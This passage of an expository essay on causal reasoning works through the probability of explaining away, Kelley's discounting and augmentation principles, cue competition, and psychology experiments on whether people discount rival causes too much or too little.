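The identity means that when causes have high prior probabilities, explaining away is hard to see in an experiment that only asks how belief in one cause changes when the other turns out to be present. Cruz and colleagues gave each cause in their mosquito experiment a prior of 70%. Their model required an average drop of about 4 points when the other cause was present, compared with an average rise of 16 when it was absent.

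### How strong the causes are

If the priors stay at .10 but both infections have a power of only .2, a fever raises the probability of the virus to .22. Finding the bacterium then lowers it to .14, whereas ruling the bacterium out raises it to .24. The drop is 7 points, less than a third of what it was with powers of .8.

The power of the virus mostly controls how much the fever raises belief in it, and the power of the bacterium mostly controls how much of that increase remains after the bacterium is found. If the virus keeps its power of .8 and only the bacterium is weak, the fever raises the probability of the virus from .10 to .44, and finding the bacterium lowers it to .25, which reverses a little over half of the increase. If instead the virus is weak and the bacterium strong, the fever raises the probability of the virus only to .18, but finding the bacterium brings it back almost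 to .10.

In both cases the probability of the virus stays above its prior. This is always so if the causes are independent and A never makes the effect less likely. To prove it, consider only the cases in which B is present. Bayes' rule, applied to those cases, gives

P(A|E,B) = P(A|B) × P(E|A,B) / P(E|B)

Because the causes are independent, P(A|B) equals the prior, P(A). The bottom of the fraction, P(E|B), is the rate of the effect among all cases with B, with or without A, so it is an average of P(E|A,B) and P(E|B only). If A never makes the effect less likely, P(E|A,B) is at least as large as P(E|B only), and therefore at least as large as the average. The fraction P(E|A,B)/P(E|B) is then at least 1, so P(A|E,B) can't be less than P(A).

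In the original example, 96.4% of patients with both infections have a fever, compared with 83.4% of all patients with the bacterium. The probability that a patient with the bacterium and a fever also has the virus is therefore .10 × .964/.834, or .12.

Belief returns exactly to the prior when the fraction is 1, which happens if A makes no difference to E once B is present. This is the case, for example, when B is sufficient for E. If the bacterium always caused a fever, patients with the bacterium would have one whether or not they also had the virus, so their fever would not be evidence about the virus.

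The proof implies that learning about B can at most cancel the increase in belief that the effect produced. In the original example, that increase was 25 points, from .10 to .35, and finding the bacterium cancels about 94% of it. When the priors are .7, the fever adds only 8 points, so no second cause, however strong, could justify a drop of more than 8 points.

Tešić gives the example of a social worker who sees bruises on a child, suspects physical abuse, and then learns that the child has haemophilia, a disorder that makes people bruise and bleed easily. Her suspicion should fall, but if haemophilia and abuse are unrelated, it shouldn't fall below where it was before she saw the bruises. Tešić cites a clinical report from the American Academy of Pediatrics warning doctors that finding a bleeding disorder does not rule out abuse.

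### How many causes there are

Suppose the fever example also includes a parasite, independent of the other two infections and with the same prior and power. A fever is then weaker evidence of the virus, because the parasite could also have caused it, and the probability of the virus rises to .28 instead of .35. If a test finds the bacterium, that probability drops to .11. If the test rules the bacterium out, it rises to .35, the same as after a fever in the original example, because only two possible infections remain.

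The drop has shrunk from 23 points to 17, and it would keep shrinking with a fourth and a fifth infection. This follows from the limit just described, because when there are more possible causes, the effect raises the probability of each one less, leaving it less room to fall back. Suppose an effect had ten independent possible causes and no others, each with a prior of .1 and each sufficient to produce it. Learning that the effect occurred would raise the probability of any one cause only to .15, and confirming another cause would then lower it by 5 points.

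Once one cause is confirmed, confirming another hardly lowers the probability of the remaining ones. The probability of the virus is .11 when tests have found the bacterium and nobody has tested for the parasite, and .10 when tests have found both.

Unlisted causes, which the leak represents, also make the drop smaller. Without any leak, a fever would raise the probability of the virus to .53, and finding the bacterium would cut it to .12, a drop of 41 points. With a leak of .3, the probability would fall from .21 to .11, a drop of 10 points. Cruz and colleagues computed the changes in belief that the model requires for three causes with equal priors and equal powers, over the whole range of both and for several sizes of leak. The changes rarely exceeded 20 points, and they were smaller when the leak was larger. The 23-point drop in the original fever example is therefore larger than most.

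### Whether the causes are related

Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 patients have both infections instead of 100, with the total for each infection unchanged. Then 20% of the patients with the bacterium also have the virus, compared with about 9% of the others. Among feverish patients, finding the bacterium lowers the probability of the virus from .37 to .23, a drop of 14 points. The drop disappears when about 350 patients have both infections, as calculated in the previous section.

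Relations of this kind are easy to find in medicine. Tešić points out that haemophilia and internal bleeding can both cause bruises, and that people with haemophilia are more likely to bleed internally. So a doctor who finds internal bleeding in a bruised patient has little reason to think haemophilia is less likely than before.

A negative relation between the causes makes the drop larger and can take belief below the prior. If only 50 patients have both infections, finding the bacterium in a feverish patient lowers the probability of the virus from .34 to .06. This is consistent with the proof, which assumed independent causes. Khemlani and Oppenheimer leave open whether it can be rational for belief to fall below its starting point. It can be if the causes tend to exclude each other or if one suppresses the effect of the other, but it is an error if the causes are independent and only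 ever promote the effect.

Even a modest positive relation between the causes can matter when the expected drop is small. In one of Rottman and Hastie's experiments, each cause was 25% likely whether or not the other was present, but participants' own estimates averaged 45% when the other cause was present and 35% when it was absent. Tešić put these averages into the model in place of the experiment's figures and recalculated what the participants should have said. The probability of a cause came to .54 given the effect, and .55 given both the effect and the other cause. Participants' actual answers averaged .58 and .56, but by this standard they should not have dropped at all.

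I would be wary of treating that as a full acquittal.

Nothing in the experiment's figures suggested that the causes were related, so the relation in the participants' estimates is itself a mistake that needs explaining. Group averages may also not match any individual's estimates.

### When is a drop too small?

Suppose an experimenter tells people only that a virus and a bacterium can each cause a fever, that the two infections are unrelated, and that a certain patient has a fever. One participant lowers her estimate for the virus by 5 points when she hears that the patient has the bacterium. If she assumes both infections are as common as in the .7 example, that is the correct drop. If she assumes they are rare and powerful, as in the original example, the correct drop is 23 points, and if she assumes they are rare and weak, it is 7. The description gives her no reason to choose one of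 these assumptions over the others. Combined with the ordinary assumption that either infection can cause a fever by itself, it implies that her estimate should fall, but not by how much.

To show that people explain away too little, researchers therefore need numbers for the priors, the powers and the leak. They can sometimes show that people explain away too much with far less information. If the causes are independent and neither ever hinders the effect, a person whose belief in the virus falls below her own prior has explained away too much, whatever the powers are.

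According to Tešić, most studies have neither told participants the priors nor asked what priors they assumed. An experimenter can state the priors and then ask participants to report them, to check that they have accepted them. Morris and Larrick instead asked people for their own estimates and used those to calculate how far each person's belief should have moved. This avoids judging people by assumptions they never made, but careless estimates make the calculation less reliable.

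Whether an experiment can detect explaining away also depends on the numbers chosen. Tešić observes that with very high priors, participants could accept every figure, reason correctly, and still show almost no drop. With priors of .9 in the fever example, the correct answers are .92 before the test and .91 after it finds the bacterium, and few people would report a one-point difference. Some researchers have used low priors for this reason. Strong causes and a small leak also make explaining away easier to detect. With priors of .1, powers of .8 and no leak, a participant who ignored the second cause would be wrong by 41 points.

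## What is the difference between discounting and augmentation?

Harold Kelley introduced the two terms as a pair in 1971. He used "discounting" to mean giving a cause a smaller role in producing an effect when other plausible causes are present, and "augmentation" to mean giving it a larger role when the effect occurred despite something that should have prevented it. *Discounting and Augmentation of Dispositional and Causal Attributions* (Van Overwalle, 2006) illustrates both with tennis. If Kim Clijsters wins a doubles tournament with Justine Henin, who has recently won several singles titles, Henin's talent is enough to explain the win, so we give Clijsters less credit. If Clijsters wins with an amateur who has never won anything, we give her more credit because she presumably made up for her partner's mistakes.

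Later researchers used both words for other inferences. Participants in two studies that report discounting may have answered quite different questions, and "augmentation" can mean a rise in belief in one cause because another cause was present or because it was absent.

### Kelley's schemas

Rosenfield and Stephan call a cause facilitative if it would lead to the effect and inhibitory if it tends to make the effect less likely. Kelley's discounting principle concerns facilitative causes. Under his augmenting principle, people give facilitative causes more credit when more inhibitory causes are present. Rosenfield and Stephan extended this to strength, so that a strong inhibitory cause should have more influence than a weak one.

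Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, distinguished two situations in which people look for causes. In the first, covariation, they have seen the effect many times and can notice which causes come and go with it. In the second, configuration, they have seen the effect only once and must rely on schemas, which are beliefs about how causes of that kind usually combine. According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer, Kelley thought that people form schemas by observing causes and effects and by manipulating causes, but he never described the process.

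An easy exam fits the schema of multiple sufficient causes, because either ability or studying is enough to pass it. A hard exam fits the schema of multiple necessary causes if passing it requires both.

Suppose half of all students are able and half study, independently, so the four combinations of ability and study are equally common. Three of them lead to a pass on the easy exam, and two of those three include ability, so a student who passes has a .67 probability of being able. If we learn that she studied, only two combinations remain, and the probability falls to .50. On the hard exam, only the combination of ability and study leads to a pass. A student who passes must therefore be able, and learning that she studied does not change the probability that she is able.

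When students fail, the results for the two exams are reversed. A student who fails the easy exam must have lacked both ability and study. A student who fails the hard exam lacked at least one of them, and the probability that she lacked ability is .67. Learning that she didn't study lowers this to .50, because the lack of study is enough to account for the failure. So people who hold the schema of multiple necessary causes should still discount, but only when the effect is absent, and they should discount the absence of a cause.

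Kelley also described a schema for effects that vary in size, in which either of two causes can produce the effect but both together produce more of it. Shaklee and Fischhoff, in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, give the example of Susan, who donates $25 to a cancer research fund. She often gives to charity, and someone close to her recently died of cancer. If $25 is a small sum for Susan, it is more likely that only one of these reasons moved her, because she would have given more if both had.

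### Was the cause present, or did it play a part?

Kelley's principle is about a cause's role in producing an effect, whereas explaining away is about whether the cause was present. Khemlani and Oppenheimer distinguish these two kinds of discounting and note that Kelley addressed the difference but almost every later model ignored it.

In the 1970s, Shaklee and Fischhoff noticed that Kelley's theory was about how people judge the influence of several causes they know to be present, but the experiments he cited in support asked people whether a second cause was present. They therefore put the two questions to separate groups, using the same 24 everyday events with two possible causes each.

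In one event, Ellen loses a tennis match. People thought she was less likely to have been weak from a recent flu if they knew that her opponent had an especially good serve. Judgments of presence fell in 37 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 9 percentage points. For judgments of influence, people estimated the probability that each cause had contributed. When they knew that both causes were present, their estimates were on average within a point of those from people who had read about only one cause. Their estimates fell, by 12 points, only when they learned that the other cause had definitely contributed.

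We can use the fever example to work out how judgments of influence should change. Of the 1,000 patients with the virus, 834 have a fever, and in 800 of them the virus would have caused one by itself. If we count these 800 as the cases in which the virus contributed, it contributed to 96% of the fevers. Among the 96 feverish patients who have both infections, it contributed to 80 fevers, or 83%. Learning that the bacterium was present should therefore lower the probability that the virus contributed from 96% to 83%, even if a test has already confirmed that the patient has the virus. Learning that the bacterium definitely contributed should lower it only a little further, to 80%.

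Shaklee and Fischhoff's participants did the opposite. They changed their answers when they learned that the other cause had contributed, but not when they learned only that it was present. This may not be an error, because the numbers in the fever example don't apply to their task. People who read about only one reason for Susan's donation could easily have imagined others, and the more alternatives they had already allowed for, the less a second reason should have changed their answers.

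In some theories, discounting comes from treating the causes as mutually exclusive. Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe Arie Kruglanski's proposal that acquiring knowledge means choosing the one valid proposition from several that cannot be true together. If "she lost because of her opponent's serve" and "she lost because of the flu" belong to such a set, accepting the first means rejecting the second entirely. Some experimenters forced this choice by using a single rating scale with the person at one end and the situation at the other, so participants could not give the situation more weight without giving the person less. Khemlani and Oppenheimer report John McClure's observation that many discounting effects disappeared once researchers used separate scales.

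Khemlani and Oppenheimer also make a distinction between discounting and explaining away that other researchers do not. In both, a person's belief in a cause rises when the effect occurs and falls when the person learns of another cause. They call it explaining away if the belief returns to its level before the effect occurred, and discounting if it drops below that level. They cite experiments that found each pattern.

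This leaves no name for the fever example, where the probability of the virus falls but stays above its prior. Under the strict definition, the example is explaining away, because a drop counts regardless of where the probability ends up.

### When an effect occurs despite an obstacle

Kelley's augmenting principle describes how people judge, but probability theory supports it only for some kinds of obstacle. It does not support it for the drug described earlier, which prevents half of all fevers whatever their cause. Learning that a feverish patient took this drug does not change the probability of the virus, which is .48 if we leave the bacterium out of the example.

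The strength of such a drug doesn't affect the probability that a feverish patient has the virus. If the drug prevents a share h of all fevers, it multiplies the fever rates with and without the virus by 1 − h, which cancels from the interaction factor. The mix of patients among the remaining fevers is therefore the same as before, so a fever that occurs despite a strong drug is no more likely to have had a strong cause. Even if the drug prevented 99% of fevers, the probability of the virus in a feverish patient who had taken it would still be .48.

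The result changes if the drug acts on only some sources of fever. Suppose it halves the leak but has no effect on fevers caused by the virus. Among patients who took it, 81% of those with the virus and 5% of those without it have a fever, and the probability that a feverish patient has the virus rises to .64. If the drug instead halves the power of the virus and has no effect on other fevers, the probability falls to .34. The obstacle then lowers belief in the cause, contrary to Kelley's principle, because the drug would probably have stopped a fever caused by the virus.

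Augmentation is correct when the influences of the causes add up. Let b be the probability of the effect with neither cause, a the amount that the facilitative cause adds, and i the amount that the inhibitory cause subtracts. The top of the interaction factor minus the bottom is

(b + a − i) × b − (b + a) × (b − i) = a × i

This is always positive, so the obstacle's presence raises belief in the other cause. Suppose an ordinary applicant has a 30% chance of getting a job. Being highly skilled adds 40 percentage points, and having a bad cold at the interview subtracts 20. Half of applicants are highly skilled, whether or not they have a cold. Of the applicants who get the job, 70% of the healthy ones and 83% of those with a cold are highly skilled.

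Kelley's principle also holds for many effects that depend on passing a threshold. Suppose a candidate needs 2 points to pass a test. Skill adds 2 points, and luck adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Skilled candidates always pass, and unskilled ones pass half the time. If half of all candidates are skilled, then two-thirds of those who pass are skilled. If noise in the room lowers everyone's score by 1 point, skilled candidates pass three-quarters of the time and unskilled ones a quarter of the time, so 75% of those who pass are skilled. If the noise lowers scores by 2 points, no unskilled candidate can pass, so everyone who passes is skilled. This fits Rosenfield and Stephan's extension of the principle to the strength of the obstacle.

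The result in the threshold example depends on how luck varies. It also holds if luck follows a normal distribution, but if extreme good luck were fairly common, passing a very high threshold could be a sign of luck rather than skill.

In the doubles example, we know Clijsters has some talent and want to infer how much. A threshold supports Kelley's principle here too. If talent is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and winning requires more than 4, winners have an average talent of 7. If a weak partner raises the requirement to 7, the average rises to 8.5.

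People's judgments about an obstacle are therefore hard to assess without knowing how they think it works. Psychologists including Bob Rehder have since run experiments with inhibitory causes.

### Other meanings of "augmentation"

Cruz and colleagues use "augmentation" for the half of explaining away in which belief in one cause rises because a rival cause turns out to be absent. This rise does not require an inhibitory cause.

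It is nevertheless closely related to Kelley's augmentation, because we can treat the absence of any obstacle as a facilitative cause. In the job example, having a cold subtracts 20 percentage points from an applicant's chances, so being healthy adds 20. Good health is then one possible reason for an applicant's success, and learning that she had a cold rules it out. Skill becomes more likely for the same reason that the virus does when a test rules out the bacterium. The same approach works for the drug that blocks every fever equally. Not taking it multiplies the chance of a fever, and causes that multiply each other's influence do not explain each other away.

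The presence of a rival cause can also raise belief in the first cause. When the effect has occurred, this happens if the causes are conjunctive, or if they are so strongly related in the population that one is good evidence of the other. Cruz and colleagues also use "augmentation" for cases where a rival's presence raises belief because indirect evidence counts against the effect. In their experiment, the effect is a disease spread by mosquitoes, and the evidence against it is the absence of a rash, like the absence of shivering in the fever example.

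The fourth meaning applies to a different graph, in which one cause has two effects. Hall and colleagues, following Ali, Chater and Oaksford (2011), use "augmentation" for an inference from one effect to the other. For example, spots make a fever more likely in a child who may have chickenpox, just as a cough did in a patient who might have the virus.

Hall and colleagues pair augmentation with discounting because the two inferences require opposite states of knowledge. Learning of a power cut makes a blown fuse less likely only if there is some evidence that the lights have gone out, whereas seeing spots makes a fever more likely only if there is still some doubt about chickenpox. Their use of "augmentation" makes for a neat experiment, but it refers to a stronger belief in an effect, while both of Kelley's principles concern causes.

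The odds ratios in the table are between the two causes, among cases where the effect occurred. I is an inhibitory cause, and C is a common cause of effects E1 and E2.

| Inference | Graph | Information received | Change in belief | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting of a cause's presence | A → E ← B | E occurred, B present | A falls | Odds ratio below 1 |
| Discounting of exclusive causes | A → E ← B | B present, whether or not E occurred | A falls to zero | A and B never occur together |
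| Augmentation (Kelley) | A → E ← I | E occurred, I present | A rises | Odds ratio above 1 |
| Augmentation (Cruz and colleagues) | A → E ← B | E occurred, B absent | A rises | Odds ratio below 1 |
| Augmentation by a rival's presence | A → E ← B | E occurred, B present | A rises | Odds ratio above 1 |
| Augmentation (Hall and colleagues) | E1 ← C → E2 | E1 occurred, C unknown | E2 rises | C makes both effects more likely |

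### Competition between cues

All the inferences in the table are about what was present on one occasion, and they assume that the strength of each cause is known. In experiments on causal learning, participants see which causes were present on a series of occasions and must estimate how strong each one is. A strong cause often lowers their estimate of a weaker cause's strength, and psychologists call this discounting too.

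Fugelsang and Thompson, in *Belief-Based and Covariation-Based Cues Affect Causal Discounting*, gave 72 students stories, including one about a police officer investigating car crashes. The officer suspects "depressurized trionic valves", a fault invented for the study. Of 15 cars with the fault, 10 had crashed, compared with none of the 5 cars without it. The students rated how likely the fault was to be responsible, and then learned of a second possible cause, either believable (severed brake lines) or unbelievable (a broken radio). This second cause was related to crashes more strongly than the valves were, equally strongly, or less strongly.

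The ratings of the valves fell in five of the six conditions, all except the one with an unbelievable alternative that was more weakly related to crashes than the valves were. A believable alternative lowered the ratings even when its relation to crashes was weaker, so the students were using what they already knew about cars as well as the figures. But the question was whether the valve fault was responsible for the crashes, and a student could have lowered her rating without changing her mind about how dangerous the fault is in general. The students may therefore have discounted the fault's role in these crashes as well as its strength as a cause.

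Lowering an estimate of strength can also be correct. Suppose a gardener gives a new fertiliser to 10 plants, and 8 of them bloom, while only 2 of her other 10 plants do. The fertiliser seems to work well. Then she realises that all the plants that bloomed stood in the sun and all the others stood in the shade. When she controls for sunlight, by comparing only plants that had the same light, the fertiliser makes no difference.

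In Spellman's *Acting as Intuitive Scientists* (1996), participants saw a series of plants that had received one liquid, both or neither, and rated how each liquid affected blooming. When the liquids tended to occur together, the ratings followed each liquid's influence with the other held constant, rather than the overall difference in blooming between plants with and without it. Spellman suggested that controlling for other causes in this way could explain some of the discounting that earlier researchers had treated as an error.

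Research on animal learning provides further examples, known as cue competition. In blocking, an animal first learns that a light predicts food. If the light then appears together with a tone before each feeding, the animal learns little about the tone. In overshadowing, the two cues appear together from the start, and the animal learns less about at least one of them than if that cue had appeared alone.

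In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a simple rule that produces both. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the total those cues predicted. If food counts as 1, training with the light alone brings the light's strength close to 1. When the tone is then added, there is almost no gap left, so the tone's strength stays near 0. If the two cues instead start together at 0 and are equally noticeable, their strengths grow until they add up to 1, and each ends at one-half.

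Blocking resembles explaining away, but the uncertainty is about whether a cause works. Suppose a white pill and a red pill each have a .50 probability of being effective against coughs, an effective pill always stops a cough, and nothing else does. A patient takes both and stops coughing, which raises the probability that the red pill is effective to .67. If the white pill is then taken alone and stops a cough, this probability returns to .50. If the white pill fails, the red pill must be effective. The arithmetic is the same as for the easy exam, with "the pill is effective" in place of "the student is able".

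Van Overwalle produced discounting and augmentation this way with 68 students. In one discounting story, two rowers passed selection rounds together, and one of them had also passed alone. The students rated the other rower as less competent when her partner had passed five rounds alone than when her partner had passed only one. In one augmentation story, people coughed less after taking a white and a red pill together but kept coughing after taking the white pill alone. In the augmentation stories, more failures by the competing person or pill tended to raise the ratings of the other, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance, possibly because those ratings were already above 7.5 out of 10.

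The pill story rules out a rival explanation for the patients' recovery, so it is closer to what Cruz and colleagues mean by augmentation. Van Overwalle presents it as a case of Kelley's augmentation, but that requires an obstacle to the effect, and a white pill that does nothing is not an obstacle.

Van Overwalle's ratings also differ from those in most studies of causal learning because they measured dispositions, such as how competent a rower is. People can believe that a player won a local tournament because of her talent and still think her talent is modest. When he later made the information harder to extract, the number of observations still affected judgments of what caused the outcome but no longer affected judgments of disposition.

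Some discounting of strength remains even after allowing for legitimate controlling. Rottman (2025), in *Causal learning with two confounded causes over weeks*, asked people to imagine taking two medicines that might improve or worsen a symptom such as insomnia. They saw 24 days of results, either in quick succession or one per day on their phones. He chose the data so that one medicine appeared to make no difference overall, but controlling for the other showed that it raised or lowered the probability of the symptom by 33 percentage points.

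In the first experiment, participants who saw the results in quick succession controlled for the other medicine, but not enough. When Rottman calculated the first medicine's influence from their memories of how often each combination had occurred, the difference between the harmful and helpful versions was 42% of what it should have been. In the daily version it was 20%, with weak evidence that participants controlled for the other medicine at all. From his two experiments, Rottman concluded that people can control for another cause over several weeks. He also found that their ratings of one medicine shifted in the opposite direction to the other's influence, even though the first medicine's own influence, with the other held constant, had not changed.

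## Did the early attribution experiments find too much discounting or too little?

Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe a disagreement over whether people discount too little or too much. It is hard to settle because experimenters asked different questions. Some asked whether a cause was present, some asked how much it contributed, and some made participants choose between two causes. Only judgments of whether a cause was present can show explaining away in the strict sense.

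### The principle of minimal causation

Kelley thought people discount because they are uncertain which of several causes was responsible. Shaklee and Fischhoff suspected that people are too certain. They proposed a principle of minimal causation, in which people look for causes until they have found just enough to account for an event, then ignore or dismiss any others. They noted that in two earlier experiments, people who knew that one cause was present were confident that the other was absent.

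Suppose Ellen lost her tennis match after a bout of flu, and people estimate how likely it is that the flu contributed. The two accounts make different predictions. If Kelley is right, the estimates should fall as soon as people hear that her opponent had a good serve, because either the flu or the serve could then have been responsible. If people follow the principle of minimal causation, the estimates should fall only when they hear that the serve definitely contributed.

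The results of Shaklee and Fischhoff's first experiment, with 165 people, supported minimal causation. Estimates of influence fell consistently (in 44 of 48 comparisons) only when people learned that the second cause had contributed.

Their third experiment made this result look less secure. They asked 53 people about 15 of the same events, and each person judged a cause both before and after learning that the other had contributed. The instructions stressed accuracy. In one event, Tom sold his skis, possibly because the slopes were too crowded and possibly because he needed money for tuition. Across all events, people lowered their estimate in 38% of cases, raised it in 33% and left it unchanged in 29%. The drops and rises both averaged close to 30 points, so they almost cancelled out.

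Shaklee and Fischhoff used this to test whether the earlier discounting had been logical. If Susan would have given more than $25 when moved by both reasons, then learning that one reason moved her should count against the other. But people who reasoned this way in the first experiment should have done the same in the third, because the events were the same. Shaklee and Fischhoff suggested that people may rely on minimal causation when they aren't thinking hard, and allow for more causes when they are. However, the third experiment both stressed accuracy and had everyone make both judgments, so either change could have made the difference.

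Minimal causation would lead to far too much discounting when the question is whether a cause was present. A doctor who dismissed the virus on finding the bacterium would cut its probability from .35 to almost zero, when it should fall only to .12. In Shaklee and Fischhoff's second experiment, which asked 162 people about presence, the average drop was only 9 points. Most people can't have been dismissing the other cause, unless their first estimates were very low. The experiment is good evidence that people change their beliefs in the right direction. But Shaklee and Fischhoff didn't ask about priors or the strengths of the causes, so we can't say whether 9 points was too much or too little.

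The US Department of Defense helped fund this research, and the 1978 version of Shaklee and Fischhoff's report describes interpreting incoming information as a routine part of command. Minimal causation would be risky in command because if people stop looking once they have one sufficient cause, their conclusion depends on which evidence arrived first. If that evidence was wrong, they may never consider the true cause.

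### When people know about both causes

Rosenfield and Stephan expected to find ordinary discounting but didn't. They analysed the answers of 120 female students who watched a videotape of an encounter group, a session in which people talk openly about their feelings. On the tape, a member named Bob argued with another member, called him stupid and ended up almost yelling.

Before watching, the students read descriptions of Bob and the group. Half read that Bob had been on his school's football and boxing teams and that the group favoured expressing hostility, both of which made hostility likely. The other half read that Bob had been in the band and the choir and that the group opposed expressing hostility, both of which made it unlikely. Rosenfield and Stephan also varied the strength of each description, for instance by saying that either a majority of the group or everyone in it held the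 view. The students then rated how much Bob's nature and the group's attitude had each affected his behaviour, on separate scales from −11 to +11.

The description of Bob affected the ratings of his nature, as expected, but the description of the group did not. When both causes favoured hostility, the average rating was 8.1 whether a majority of the group or all of it approved, so there was no discounting. When both causes worked against hostility, the average was about 6.6 whether a majority or everyone disapproved, so there was no augmentation either.

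In a second experiment, 119 students read about only one of the causes, and some discounting and augmentation now appeared. Students who knew only about Bob rated the group's attitude .8 on average if his background strongly suggested hostility and 2.2 if it weakly suggested hostility. They rated it 3.9 if his background strongly suggested that he would not be hostile and 1.9 if it weakly suggested that he would not be. Among students who knew only about the group, ratings of Bob's nature moved in the expected directions, but only by .4, which was not statistically significant.

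Rosenfield and Stephan concluded that once people have information about a cause, learning about another cause no longer changes their judgment of the first. They found support in a 1968 experiment by R. A. Jones and colleagues, in which observers judged the attitudes of people who had been offered different amounts of money to do a task. The observers discounted only when they hadn't been told what those people thought of the task beforehand.

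The result is less surprising under the strict definition, because explaining away requires some uncertainty about whether the cause is present. Once a test has confirmed that a patient has the virus, for example, finding the bacterium can't make the virus less likely. The descriptions of Bob removed much of that uncertainty. The students were also rating how much each cause affected Bob, so the lack of discounting is a problem for Kelley's principle more than for explaining away.

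### Character and situation

The best-known evidence that people discount too little comes from judgments of character. Gilbert and Malone (1995) review three decades of research on the correspondence bias: people often conclude that someone was disposed to act as they did, even when logic suggests they shouldn't. In a typical experiment, people read an essay and tend to infer that the writer agrees with it, even though they know the writer was assigned a side.

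People make some allowance for the situation. In the experiments that Rosenfield and Stephan reviewed, observers attributed behaviour less to character when the circumstances led them to expect that behaviour. Critics say people allow too little for the situation, and whether that is true depends on how powerful the situation was.

Suppose half of all students favour a policy, and a lecturer picks 100 students at random and tells them to write an essay supporting it. If they all comply, the probability that the writer of any given essay favours the policy should stay at .50. If a fifth of the opponents refuse, 50 supporters and 40 opponents write essays, and the probability rises to .56. An observer who thinks that many opponents would refuse should therefore treat an essay as some evidence that its writer favours the policy, even knowing that the lecturer chose the side.

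Morris and Larrick applied this kind of reasoning to the whole debate. In two studies, they measured both people's assumptions about the causes and the conclusions people drew. The results supported their view that some of the discounting earlier researchers had called biased was coherent given those assumptions.

Someone who reasons perfectly can still infer too much about the writer if they greatly overestimate how many students would refuse the lecturer's instructions. According to Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), Gilbert and Malone proposed such unrealistic expectations about behaviour as one source of the bias, along with not noticing the situation and misreading the behaviour itself. Morris and Larrick's result therefore makes it less likely that people discount badly, but it does not show whether they judge character well.

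The size of the bias also varies from person to person. *Correspondence Bias* describes a scale for measuring these differences, which turned out to be distinct from differences in intelligence. An average may therefore combine people who discount by about the right amount with others who hardly discount at all.

### When two reasons seem more likely than one

Leddo, Abelson and Gross (1984) had participants read stories, such as one about John's decision to attend Dartmouth College, and rate how likely various explanations were. Participants often rated a pair of reasons as more likely than one of those reasons alone, although discounting might seem to imply a preference for explanations with a single cause.

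Taken literally, these ratings are impossible. Whenever two reasons are both true, each one is true, so the pair can't be more likely than either. In the fever example, 35% of feverish patients have the virus and only 4% have both infections. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

It is a different mistake from failing to discount. The probability of the pair is

P(A,B|E) = P(B|E) × P(A|E,B)

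Explaining away makes the last term smaller than P(A|E), so the pair is less likely. But even someone who didn't discount would have no reason to rate the pair as more likely than a single cause, because multiplying by a probability can't make a number larger. We therefore can't tell from the ratings whether people discounted, although McClure's 1998 review, as Khemlani and Oppenheimer describe it, counted this study among those that found no discounting.

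The participants may also have understood a single reason to mean the only reason, in which case they could have been right. When the infections each have a prior of .7, 57% of feverish patients have both, and only 21% have the virus alone. The infections still explain each other away, since finding the bacterium lowers the probability of the virus from .78 to .73. Most people probably have several reasons for choosing a college, so a pair of reasons could easily be more likely than one reason alone.

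### Scales that force people to discount

McClure's main criticism was that many experimenters had used a single scale running from "person" to "situation". Suppose someone judging a car crash rates the driver's carelessness 7 out of 10 as a cause and the icy road 3. She then learns that the road was much icier than she had thought, and raises its rating to 8 without changing her mind about the driver. On separate scales, her rating of the driver would stay at 7, so she hasn't discounted anything. On a single scale, she can only mark the balance between the two causes, so her answer would move toward "situation" and the researcher would record this as discounting.

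*Discounting Attributions and Multiple Determinants* (McClure et al., 1993) noted that many examples of strong discounting came from single scales or from questions that forced people to choose one cause. McClure's later review concluded that discounting is less common than psychologists had assumed, and that it depends on how the causes interact and whether they are related. These factors also affect how much discounting is correct, so people who discount in some situations but not others may be reasoning sensibly.

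The criticism doesn't apply to every experiment. Rosenfield and Stephan used separate scales and still found some discounting when people knew about only one cause. Shaklee and Fischhoff asked participants to estimate the probability that a single cause was present, so participants didn't have to lower one cause to raise the other.

In their reply to McClure, Khemlani and Oppenheimer argue that discounting is widespread, though it doesn't always occur. They cite a 2009 paper by Oppenheimer and Monin, *Investigations in Spontaneous Discounting*, as an example of research designed to rule out discounting produced by the method itself. They also give everyday examples, such as an author who blames a bad review on the reviewer's attachment to a rival theory rather than concluding that her manuscript is poor.

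The experiments in *Spontaneous Discounting of Availability in Frequency Judgment Tasks* (Oppenheimer, 2004) looked for discounting without asking people about causes. Participants estimated how common surnames were. People often make such estimates by noticing how easily examples come to mind, which is called the availability heuristic. But a name can also come to mind easily because someone famous has it. Oppenheimer found that people relied less on this heuristic when a name was famous or was their own.

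This fits the pattern of explaining away. The ease of remembering a name is the effect, and fame accounts for it, so that ease becomes weaker evidence that the name is common. Participants did not have to trade one cause against the other on a scale. But we can't tell from the estimates whether people discounted by the right amount, because that depends on how strongly each person thought fame and frequency affect memory.

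### Treating evidence as a fixed sum

People may also assume a trade-off between causes that the problem doesn't require. The blog post *New paper shows how and why important evidence is ignored in medicine* (2019) describes a screening test that comes back positive for 90% of people with a serious disease, 90% of people with a harmless condition and 10% of people with neither. If each condition affects 5% of people, a positive result raises the probability of each to about 25%. People may be tempted to dismiss the result as evidence of the disease because the harmless condition would produce it just as often.

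Both probabilities can rise because most people have neither condition, and those people rarely test positive. The tempting answer would be correct if every patient had exactly one of the two conditions, but not if the conditions merely never occurred together. If 5% of people had the disease, a different 5% had the harmless condition and the other 90% had neither, a positive result would still raise each probability to 25%.

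Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado (2019), in *The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation*, found this mistake in three experiments. They argue that people treat support for one explanation as a loss for the other, so evidence that favours both equally seems to favour neither. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cross-Examining Our “Fixed Pie” Approach to Truth* describes one scenario, in which Ann takes a test for explosives. The test has a 94% chance of being positive if she handled explosives, and the same chance if she handled a deck of cards, as she says she did. Participants who considered positive results correctly answered that they supported both claims on only 40% of trials, and said they couldn't tell on about as many. With negative results, participants answered correctly more than 80% of the time.

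The mistake was hard to correct. In the second experiment, with 193 people, telling participants that both explanations might be false helped only slightly. Those who answered "cannot tell" were as confident as those who answered correctly, so they seem to have considered the evidence irrelevant, not to have been unsure how to interpret it. In the third experiment, with 201 people, telling participants the rate of false positives made no meaningful difference.

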